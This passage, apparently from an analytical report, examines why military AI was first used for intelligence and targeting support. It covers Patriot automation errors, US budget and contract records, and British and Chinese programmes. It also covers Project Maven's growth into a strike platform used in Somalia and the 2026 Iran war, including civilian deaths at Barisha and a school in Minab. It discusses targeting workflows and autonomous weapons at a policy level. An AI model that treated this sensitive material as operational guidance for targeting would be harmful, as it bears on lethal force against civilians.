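Prediction and judgment are also harder to separate than the theory requires. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI moves parts of judgment into the software. A program that ranks 40 vehicles has to weigh a launcher against a fuel truck, using weights that somebody chose before the officer saw the list. If the paper is right, counting the decisions people still make will overstate how much judgment they exercise.

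### The cost of a mistake

If software labels a hay baler as a launcher, an analyst can delete the label in seconds, but nobody can undo a strike on the farmer driving the baler. A program that is wrong one time in ten may therefore be useful for analysis and unacceptable in a weapon. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that staff can also check a vehicle classifier's labels and retrain it if it keeps failing. The article says that language models used for intelligence analysis and planning present a different challenge. A plan, unlike a label, has no single right answer to compare it with.

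This explanation fits software that sorts video for later study better than it fits newer targeting software, which lets a user go from a detection to a strike order on the same screen, perhaps before anyone deletes a false label.

### Rules, suppliers and military culture

Law and policy have probably held back some autonomous weapons, but US policy does not ban them. Hawley, who has worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, says a requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on how the Army developed or operated such systems. Nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and officials could treat it as met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

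Suppliers have also objected to some military uses of AI, including intelligence work as well as weapons. Google left Maven in 2018 after employees protested against the programme, which was then analysing drone footage. In 2026 the government wanted to remove contract terms that restricted the use of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

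Military culture may also have favoured intelligence software. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that armed forces increasingly fight a digital representation of the enemy. Officers who already follow a war as symbols on a screen don't have to change much to accept software that adds more symbols.

Professional training could also affect how far officers rely on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Participants identified targets in a hypothetical military task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers conclude that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but they say they cannot prove it. Even if they could, the finding would be more relevant to how future officers use software than to why their superiors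 bought it.

### Computers small enough to fly

Software that analyses satellite pictures can run in a data centre, and the analyst can wait another minute for the result. A small attack drone has to carry its own camera, processor and battery, and it must recognise a moving vehicle from shaky video before flying past it. If the drone sends the video elsewhere for analysis, it needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

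These limits help explain why autonomous attack was slow to reach cheap drones. They apply much less to ships and air-defence batteries, which have large radars and plenty of electrical power. King acknowledges that armed forces have for years used automated weapons such as Patriot and the naval systems Aegis and Phalanx.

### The test of air defence

Any explanation has to account for the early use of automated firing in air defence, where a mistake can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Patriot, which has manual and automatic firing modes, is a useful test because the same equipment is used against both aircraft and missiles.

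When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies had supported the view that the software was too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably when used against aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to direct step by step. The Army came to trust that mode too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the 11 engagements Hawley counts hit friendly aircraft. He had warned about the danger in a 1992 paper. After the second incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation.

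Hardware made automatic fire possible for Patriot, but it does not explain why the Army first discouraged automatic fire against aircraft and then used it against missiles. The requirement for human control did not prevent the accidents of 2003. Unwatched video was not a reason for automatic fire, but a broader shortage of human time was. Patriot crews had only seconds to act, while intelligence analysts did not have enough hours to watch all their video.

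Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory explains Patriot better. "Shoot down the incoming missile" is an unusually simple judgment, so it is easy to automate. But the radar data could be misleading, which puts Patriot closer to the category in which the theory predicts targeting errors. The theory therefore predicts the accidents better than the Army's decision to take the risk.

The cost of error fails this test by itself, since air defence should then have been among the last things to automate. It passes once the cost of waiting is included. A commander has reason to let a machine act without approval when

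*p* × *H* < *W*

where *p* is the extra chance that the machine picks a wrong target compared with a person, *H* is the harm a wrong choice would do, and *W* is the expected loss from waiting for a person.

In an invented example, if *p* is 5 percent and shooting down a friendly aircraft does 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 5 units. Automatic fire looks worthwhile if waiting means that a missile will probably destroy a base, doing 50 units of harm, but not if the object is probably an aircraft and a second look does only 1 unit of harm. For a label on a satellite picture, *H* may be a few seconds of an analyst's time, so almost any useful classifier is worth running.

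This rule explains both early uses. Mistakes in image analysis did little harm, while delays in missile defence could do a great deal. In most attacks on people and vehicles on the ground, mistakes did more harm than in image analysis, and delays did less than in missile defence. However, the rule describes what a well-informed commander would do, and commanders may not know *p*. In 2003, the Army clearly thought its system made fewer mistakes than it did.

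### What cheaper chips and more jamming would change

The explanations lead to different forecasts, though they can all be partly true.

| Main reason AI went to intelligence first | If chips get cheaper | If jamming spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Too much data for analysts | Drones sort more of their own video; autonomous attack becomes attractive if pilots are scarce too | Drones send short reports instead of video |
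| Better fit with the task | Little change in attacks, because judgment stays difficult | Sensor data get worse, so autonomous attacks fail more often |
| Cheaper mistakes and delays | Autonomous attack spreads if better recognition cuts errors | It spreads where losing the link means losing the target and few civilians are nearby |
| Law, policy and culture | Countries with the same chips behave differently | Commanders press for looser rules |
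| Hardware limits | Autonomous attack spreads quickly to cheap drones | It spreads faster still |

Where autonomous drones first become common would help distinguish between these forecasts. If the consequences of mistakes matter most, the drones should appear over trenches and at sea well before towns. If hardware was the main obstacle, armies will put the same software in nearly every drone and use it nearly everywhere. If two armies buy the same drone and only one lets it choose targets, rules or culture probably made the difference.

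Waiting for human approval to fire is a greater disadvantage when the enemy acts faster or jams communications, because an operator cannot authorize a strike by a drone that has lost its link. An army that has kept people in charge of firing because mistakes do serious harm may therefore give up that control when its opponent automates, even if its own software has become no better at distinguishing soldiers from farmers.

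## What contracts, budgets and inventories show

If cheaper chips and heavier jamming are pushing armies towards autonomous weapons, the shift should appear in what they buy before it appears in how they fight. Most of the public records are American. The older ones, which count projects and contracts, are consistent with AI having gone mostly into intelligence and decision support, but they are too vague to prove it. The request for fiscal 2027, the US budget year that began in October 2026, is more specific and suggests the opposite, because the Pentagon asked for much more money for drones and other uncrewed systems than for targeting software.

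### The Pentagon's list of AI projects

In April 2021 the Pentagon produced its first inventory of AI projects. Its Joint AI Center searched unclassified budget documents for research and procurement and found 685 projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, breaks the total down by service in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Army had 232 projects, the Navy 215, the Air Force and Space Force together 80, the Marine Corps 33, and the rest of the department 125.

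About 88 percent of the projects came from research budgets, so most were things the Pentagon was still trying to build. Project Maven was one of the few warfighting systems already in operation.

The inventory does not list each project's purpose or cost. AI is usually part of a larger programme, and the budget documents did not list its cost separately. To learn what the projects were for, GAO interviewed officials from more than 20 Pentagon organisations. It concluded that warfighting AI focused on recognising targets in surveillance data, recommending moves and weapons to troops, and making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The first two are decision support. This is decent evidence for the claim about intelligence, but it comes from interviews, and nobody knows how many of the 685 projects fall into each category.

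GAO also compared the project titles with a list of 88 major weapon systems and found clear links to 17, including the MQ-9 drone. Most of the other projects weren't tied to a particular weapon system but could be used in several.

The count also leaves out classified projects and anything funded from operations and maintenance budgets. Classified projects could include autonomous weapons, while operations budgets pay for much everyday software, so the omissions could make autonomous weapons look like a smaller or larger share of military AI than they are.

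Newer inventories do not fill the gap. The federal government's 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses of AI, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, but it excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop. In 2026 GAO reviewed 13 hand-picked AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that the agencies collect lessons from such purchases more systematically. That sample is too small and selective to show what the Pentagon buys overall.

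### Contracts and their ceilings

Researchers writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have counted federal AI contracts three times. They search a commercial database for contracts whose description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, give the results of all three rounds:

| Study | Contracts dated | Number | Money obligated | Potential value |
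|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

Obligated money is what the government has legally committed to pay. Potential value is the most it could pay if it placed every order the contract allows. The periods differ in length, and the 2024 study gives slightly different dates for the first two, so the growth rates are rough.

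In the latest round, the Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value of federal AI contracts, measured by their ceilings, but only about three quarters of the contracts (1,319 of 1,743).

None of this shows what the software does. The researchers sort contracts by the supplier's industry, and 98 percent of the spending falls under professional and technical services or information services. A company that labels drone video and one that writes autopilots could both fall into the first group. Searching for "AI" also misses any missile contract that describes its target-recognition program as a seeker upgrade.

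The contract ceilings are a bigger problem than the categories. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, found 226 contracts with ceilings of $15 million each and 25 with ceilings of $30 million each, to which the government had not yet obligated any money. Those ceilings total $4.1 billion, about 90 percent of that year's headline figure of $4.6 billion. In the 2026 round, the government had obligated less than eight cents for each dollar of potential value.

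Reports about Maven often give funding figures that don't show how much was spent or on what. Congress provided $250 million for the project in the defence act for fiscal 2021. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS, but that was a limit on future orders. The contract did not cover the Maven Smart System (MSS), the targeting and intelligence software, until that autumn.

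In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that MSS become a "program of record", an established programme in the Pentagon's budget. His memo promised "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The change should also make planned spending easier to track, because a yearly budget request is a much better guide to it than a contract ceiling.

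### The 2026 and 2027 requests by kill-chain step

The *Overview* (2026) of the 2027 request from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists $58.5 billion for AI and command networks and $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems". The table sorts the main lines by kill-chain step, but only approximately, because the Pentagon doesn't organise its budget that way. The 2026 figures come from DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), and a dash marks a line with no matching total for that year.

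| Kill-chain step | Budget line | 2026 request ($ billion) | 2027 request ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find to target, plus command | MSS and the Joint Fires Network | – | 2.3 |
| Any step, plus office work | Applied AI | – | 6.8 |
| No particular step | Data centres and other AI computing | – | 46.0 |
| No particular step | AI research | – | 2.2 |
| Mostly find, track and engage | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 13.4 | 54.0 |
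| Engage, in defence | Counter-drone systems | 3.1 | 14.4 to 20.6 |

The Pentagon's request for uncrewed systems is more than 20 times its combined request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a battle-management system that complements MSS. Adding the whole applied-AI line, which also pays for communications and business software, raises the decision-support total to $9.1 billion. The request for uncrewed systems is still about six times that amount.

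Only the computing money could change the ranking. If all $46.0 billion of it counted as decision support, that category would total $55.1 billion, slightly more than uncrewed systems. The Pentagon wants data centres, regional computing centres near its commands and computers in containers for use in the field. Counting all of this as decision support would be too generous, because such machines can train a drone to recognise tanks as well as run a chatbot for staff officers.

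More money goes to drones and other uncrewed systems than clearly goes to decision support. The claim that military AI is concentrated in intelligence and targeting support fits what US forces had adopted by the early 2020s better than it fits what the Pentagon now plans to buy.

These are plans, though, and Congress may not pay for them. All $46.0 billion for computing and $39.2 billion of the money for uncrewed systems are in a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately from the annual defence appropriation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones and AI among the priorities the Pentagon chose to fund this way. Without the package, AI would be left with at most $12.5 billion and uncrewed systems with $14.8 billion. The money for uncrewed systems would still be more than six times the request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network.

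Requested Pentagon funding for autonomous systems is growing less dramatically than some headlines suggested. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office set up in 2025, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the 2027 request would give it up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance, under coordinated oversight, so part of the increase is regrouping. Requests for autonomous systems rose about fourfold between the two years, from $13.4 billion to $54.0 billion, and changed definitions may account for some of that rise.

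The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) uses the figure of $20.6 billion in two ways. One chapter describes it as counter-drone money. A later chapter and the briefing slides apply it to a group that includes attack drones, counter-drone systems and the MQ-25, a refuelling drone. Adding up every figure labelled "drone" would count billions of dollars twice. The slides put the total for drones and counter-drone systems at just over $74 billion.

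### Drone money and autonomous weapons

The budget's drone heading covers "remotely operated" systems, and no public line in it separates drones that a pilot steers into a tank from those that can find the tank by themselves. A large drone budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large budget for weapons that choose their own targets.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows where the $39.2 billion in the separate package would go:

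- $16.9 billion buys uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles.
- $13.5 billion pays for leased sites, thousands of containers and commercial transport to keep them supplied.
- Software and testing that let groups of machines work together get $4.5 billion.
- The last $4.3 billion goes to staff, training, exercises and upkeep.

The $4.5 billion for what the Pentagon calls "collaborative autonomy" is the most informative of these, because it pays largely for software and can be compared with other software. It is nearly twice the request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network. Part of the money would develop "intent-based tasking", in which a commander states a goal and the machines work out how to achieve it. The goal could be an attack, a supply run or a search, and the description does not imply that the machines would fire without approval. But an army would need this kind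 of software before it could have swarms that select targets.

The rest of the drone money is harder to interpret, because most of a drone's price covers the airframe, sensors and explosives. In a hypothetical example with invented prices, an army buys 100,000 attack drones for $20,000 each, or $2 billion in total. If the computer needed to recognise vehicles adds $500 per drone, making every drone autonomous would cost another $50 million, an increase of only 2.5 percent. Neither a large drone budget nor a flat one therefore shows whether autonomy is spreading.

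The comparison is also biased because it counts drone airframes as autonomy but does not count satellite radar as intelligence. The same package includes $7.7 billion for radar satellites that detect and track aircraft, which the Pentagon lists under space and so leaves out of the AI total. Adding them to the $9.1 billion for decision support gives $16.8 billion, almost exactly what the Pentagon wants from the package for buying uncrewed systems. Uncrewed systems still rank higher if one counts the whole $54.0 billion, but the margin depends heavily on which hardware one includes.

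The label "AI" causes a similar problem with weapons. The package lists $7.0 billion for Patriot interceptors under munitions. Neither the AI total nor the autonomous-systems total includes them, even though Patriot can fire automatically. GAO's 2022 report repeats a Congressional Research Service statement that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory in April 2021. That can be true only under a definition that excludes defences such as Patriot.

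Secret spending could change any of these comparisons. One budget line, "AI-Enabled Deterrence", is worth $2.4 billion, slightly more than MSS and the Joint Fires Network combined, and its only description in the public document is that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". Some details of the drone package are classified too.

Even a complete budget would be a poor guide to how often forces use a technology, because it measures only cost. Once the Pentagon has paid for targeting software, using it on another thousand targets costs relatively little, but a one-way attack drone has to be replaced after a single flight. A military could use decision support in every strike, never let a machine choose a target, and still spend most of its money on drones.

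The budget is mainly relevant to the first condition of the flash-war argument, that both sides have weapons able to attack without approval. It funds machines that could be given that ability, but whether commanders would switch it on depends on orders and software settings. The clearest defensive item, $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites against drones, is also the least worrying because it gives the enemy little to respond to.

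### Logistics, maintenance and planning

The US records also include programmes for logistics and administration, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to have the advantage. These programmes are much less visible than drones.

One is a planning tool called the Resilient Logistics Operations and Analytics Demonstrator, or RELOAD. The Department of War describes it as predictive decision support for checking whether a war plan can be supplied. For example, planners might need to know whether fuel would reach a force sent across the Pacific. The software is meant to identify shortfalls and help officials decide which technology to buy to close them. It can affect a war without proposing targets, by making one plan look feasible and another hopeless.

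Aircraft maintenance software has a much older design. In GAO's example, mechanics enter details of a fault in a fixed format, and the program diagnoses the cause using rules written by maintenance experts. Newer predictive programs are trained on past breakdowns to forecast the next one. GAO warns that a model trained on vehicles in the desert may perform poorly in places where different faults occur.

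The Navy's Undersea Warfare Decision Support System is closer to combat. It is meant to give ships, submarines and aircraft a shared picture of what is happening underwater and to help crews plan and carry out missions. GAO listed it in 2022 as still in development. Hunting a submarine requires finding and tracking it as well as planning, so the program belongs to several steps of the kill chain.

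Publicly disclosed funding for this sort of work is small. The 2027 package has $500 million for a group of AI projects covering maintenance, manufacturing, cyber operations and intelligence reporting, and the Department of War doesn't break down the sum. The $13.5 billion for "contested logistics" mostly buys containers, sites and transport for drones rather than logistics AI.

The gap between intelligence and logistics may partly reflect how programmes are counted. The 2021 inventory left out operations and maintenance budgets, where one would expect to find spending on software that orders spare parts. Maintenance programmes may also be missed because nobody labelled them as AI. The records therefore show that intelligence programmes are easier to find, but not that intelligence received more AI than logistics did.

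### China and Britain

The best-known attempt to do the same for China is *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. It examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. The buyers wanted AI for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. GAO found a similar range in the United States. But the study covers only published contracts, not secret ones, and they predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which changed what armies wanted from drones.

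The most useful list of British military AI programmes is in *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. It covers 26 Ministry of Defence programmes that develop AI for warfare, and the group believes it is the first public list of its kind. Drone Wars UK opposes the development of autonomous weapons and chose programmes connected with fighting, so the list cannot be used to measure how much British military AI goes into supply or repairs. It also does not weight programmes by cost.

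Many of the programmes on the list help people find things or decide what to do. Project Spotter supports Defence Intelligence, the Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors with weapons and commanders, and the Royal Air Force wants an "intelligent virtual assistant" for the crew of its next combat aircraft. But the list also includes uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed ones, and a counter-drone system called Sapient. The ministry refused to explain three air force programmes, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon, so more than a tenth of the programmes on the list are known only by name.

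British spending figures are no clearer than American ones. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that had won places on a four-year arrangement to develop decision software for Asgard, the army's programme for faster targeting. Some documents put the arrangement's total value at between £180 million and £216 million, while others suggest that each of its five parts is worth that much. The ministry has also said that Asgard is backed by more than £1 billion, but it has described Asgard as part of a £1 billion Digital Targeting Web, so both figures may refer to the same money.

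Asgard also shows why programmes get harder to sort by kill-chain step as they mature. Its 2026 contracts cover the "decide" step, which fits decision support, but the army's 2025 trial in Estonia combined targeting software with two kinds of one-way attack drone. The army counts one of them, the DART 250, among the new ways of fighting that Asgard introduced. A budget analyst could reasonably classify the programme as either decision support or weapons.

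## The United States: Project Maven from drone video to the Iran war

Project Maven changed in the same way as Britain's Asgard, but earlier and on a much larger scale. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to label objects in drone video. By 2026 an officer could use the software that grew out of it to find a target, pick a weapon and order the strike on one screen. Pentagon officials credit that software with helping US forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Decision support appears to be a much larger part of American military AI when measured by attacks than by dollars in the 2027 budget request.

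### Drone video and the Barisha strike

"Maven" can mean either Project Maven or the Maven Smart System (MSS). Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that develops, among other things, models that recognise objects in images. MSS is the platform on which officers see what those models have detected, along with much other information, and act on it. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and, according to CSIS, has been the main industrial partner ever since.

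US forces were already using the models by then. Much of what the public knows about this period comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on the book, dates the first deployments to December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. The developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The man in charge of integrating the models told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

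The early models were poor. Their detection accuracy was below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Nobody has published an accuracy figure for Somalia.

In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching the video had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected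 his claim, opened a second review after NPR investigated, and never released the results.

The software made no reported mistake in Barisha. It correctly detected a vehicle but could not show who was inside, so a commander had to judge that during a raid. He faced that decision only because the software had detected the vehicle. Software can determine which decisions people face, even when a person makes the fatal judgment.

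### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, keeps data on alleged US strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. In November 2026, it and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's investigation, which mainly compares the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers needed to calculate deaths per strike.

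| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to a higher toll per strike.

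Maven could have contributed to both. Software that finds targets faster should lead to more strikes if it works, and software that is often wrong could make strikes worse. But the rules for strikes had also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the numbers without Maven.

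Shabibi names these other causes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. That would be far more informative than a before-and-after comparison.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, archived in 2025, gives a lower estimate of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. That estimate covers only declared or likely US actions, and only reports that Airwars grades as fair or that US forces have confirmed. The four years in the new comparison alone add up to 104. Either the investigation included weaker reports or Airwars has since revised its data.

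The Somalia figures count slightly against the claim that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. If Maven had made targeting much more precise, deaths per strike would probably have fallen, but they rose. Looser rules could have hidden an improvement, though, so this evidence is also weak.

### How a strike passes through MSS

In 2024, the version of MSS used by Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Manson. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many are in incompatible formats, and analysts used to move between terminals, sometimes carrying printouts. MSS puts everything on one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems and moved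 detections between them by hand.

Computer-vision detections appear on the screen in yellow boxes, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. Reported accuracy figures show how much depends on this check. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* reports that US officials told Bloomberg it could fall below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq, where the weather can quickly change the landscape. These figures may not describe the models of late 2026. They also don't separate launchers that the software misses from lorries that it labels as launchers, and only the second kind of error puts a lorry driver in danger.

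Once the analyst has confirmed the launcher, a user selects it as a target. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The map can also show friendly forces and civilians, but the criteria shown do not include how the enemy government will respond to the strike.

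The user then orders the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, the user judges the damage from the same feeds, which show whether the launcher is burning.

Palantir later added language models to MSS through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, another offers assistants with access to a command's own data, and a third lets people who can't program build functions that run on a language model. A library of disclosure rules also helps staff work out what intelligence they may share with allies. When the Iran war began, these tools ran on Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace.

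Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. He said they also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and develop possible responses. Hoffman and Kim advised leaving this second use to people. It is also harder to check, because an analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture but cannot use the picture to confirm a paragraph explaining why the launcher has moved.

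### How fast can checking go?

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, targeting is fifty times faster, and work that took an hour takes 72 seconds.

A gain that large would leave almost no time for human checking. Say that people used to spend a share *h* of the total time on judgment, and that software makes everything else *s* times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

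1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

The speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, however good the software gets. By Cukor's estimate, analysis once took about 3 percent of the time. If it still took that long and software did everything else instantly, the process would be about 33 times faster. A tenfold gain is therefore possible even if analysts think for as long as they did before, but a fiftyfold gain would require software to reduce the time spent on analysis too.

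Both officials were giving rough impressions, perhaps of different tasks, so the calculation does not show what happens in a real headquarters. But it does help test a common claim among supporters of MSS, that all the time saved comes from drudgery. Beyond a certain speed, this cannot be true, because the time saved would be more than the drudgery took.

### From Iraq to Iran

In February 2024 US forces used Maven to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Brennan Center says the Maven Smart System has also been used in Yemen and Ukraine. By 2025 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, including recommendations to dismiss a target.

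The largest test was Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli attacks. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. CSIS reports that MSS helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

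CSIS doesn't say how it arrived at the earlier figure, and the number of targets struck in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long people considered each target, because many teams work at once and planners can choose buildings and bases weeks before a war. The pace also fell after the first day, to an average of about 325 targets a day, or about a third of the opening rate, if US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days.

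Accounts differ on how much of this was Claude's work. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials quoted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times story, said that Claude does not directly create targets but works with MSS and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a point of interest becomes a target when an officer accepts it.

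In July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. King had forecast that AI would make strikes faster and campaigns slower. The Iran war fits that forecast so far, although King expected campaigns to slow because troops would be afraid to move. The war is a poor guide to flash wars, because nothing in the public record suggests that Iran had comparable software to speed up its own decisions.

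### A hundred thousand users

MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to the Iran war, but the war may have made little difference. Palantir says the number of users had been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have grown to about 50,000 in January and over 120,000 in September.

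In March, Feinberg ordered that MSS become a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps widened access to it on 1 October, and the Coast Guard plans to adopt it too.

MSS users don't necessarily pick targets, since the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley*. Stanley told the September conference that the Pentagon is "really good" at tactical uses. He said his job has shifted to supply chains because hitting 13,000 targets in 38 days raises the question of whether the military could sustain that pace for months.

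### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the US military had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. President Trump had earlier tried to claim otherwise.

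The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite pictures show that a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The school got separate entrances around the same time, and an outdoor play area is visible by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website, but US target data still listed the building as part of the base.

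An intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strike, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Investigators regard the undelivered note and systems that didn't share data as the two central failures, according to the same report. The New York Times story adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had concentrated on missiles and other countries.

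The investigators also looked into whether AI was to blame. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who agreed. By November O'Connor could cite several media reports that listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

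These accounts can both be true. Nothing public suggests that a computer-vision model labelled the school a naval base. People had classified it that way years earlier, when that was correct, and failed to update the entry. But planners may have trusted the old entry more because it appeared on a modern screen beside fresh data. It is unknown whether they did, or whether MSS proposed, ranked or merely displayed the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this on 12 March. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, an official told KEYT, but Central Command wanted to look further into failures that went back years. The Pentagon had still not released the findings in late November.

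The military had years to recheck the building at Minab, which didn't move, so the pace of the first day is a weaker explanation than it looks, though critics often blame it. Lack of time is a real obstacle when the target is a launcher that can drive off. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare an old picture of each site with a new one, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one working day for 63 people. The Pentagon had about 50,000 people on MSS at the time. Someone had to decide that rechecking was worth doing, and it is unclear whether anybody asked for it.

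Software could have helped here. Computer vision is good at comparing two satellite images and marking a new wall, and MSS is supposed to fix the failure of separate systems to share a note. Minab may turn out to be a case of too little AI as much as too much. That would support connecting more data and flagging old entries, but producing target lists faster would do neither.

### The argument over whether it helps

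Supporters of MSS say that it makes targeting faster without making it worse. Their best argument is how bad the old process was. Each time someone copied coordinates from one of eight or nine systems to another, they could get them wrong, and analysts who spent the day collecting data had little time left to think about it. With friendly forces and civilians on the same map as the target, a commander should be less likely to overlook them. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

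Nearly all the evidence officials offer is about output, such as targets struck, number of users and speed. None of it measures how often strikes hit the wrong target. Admiral Cooper said in March that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", but the public can check only the claim about speed.

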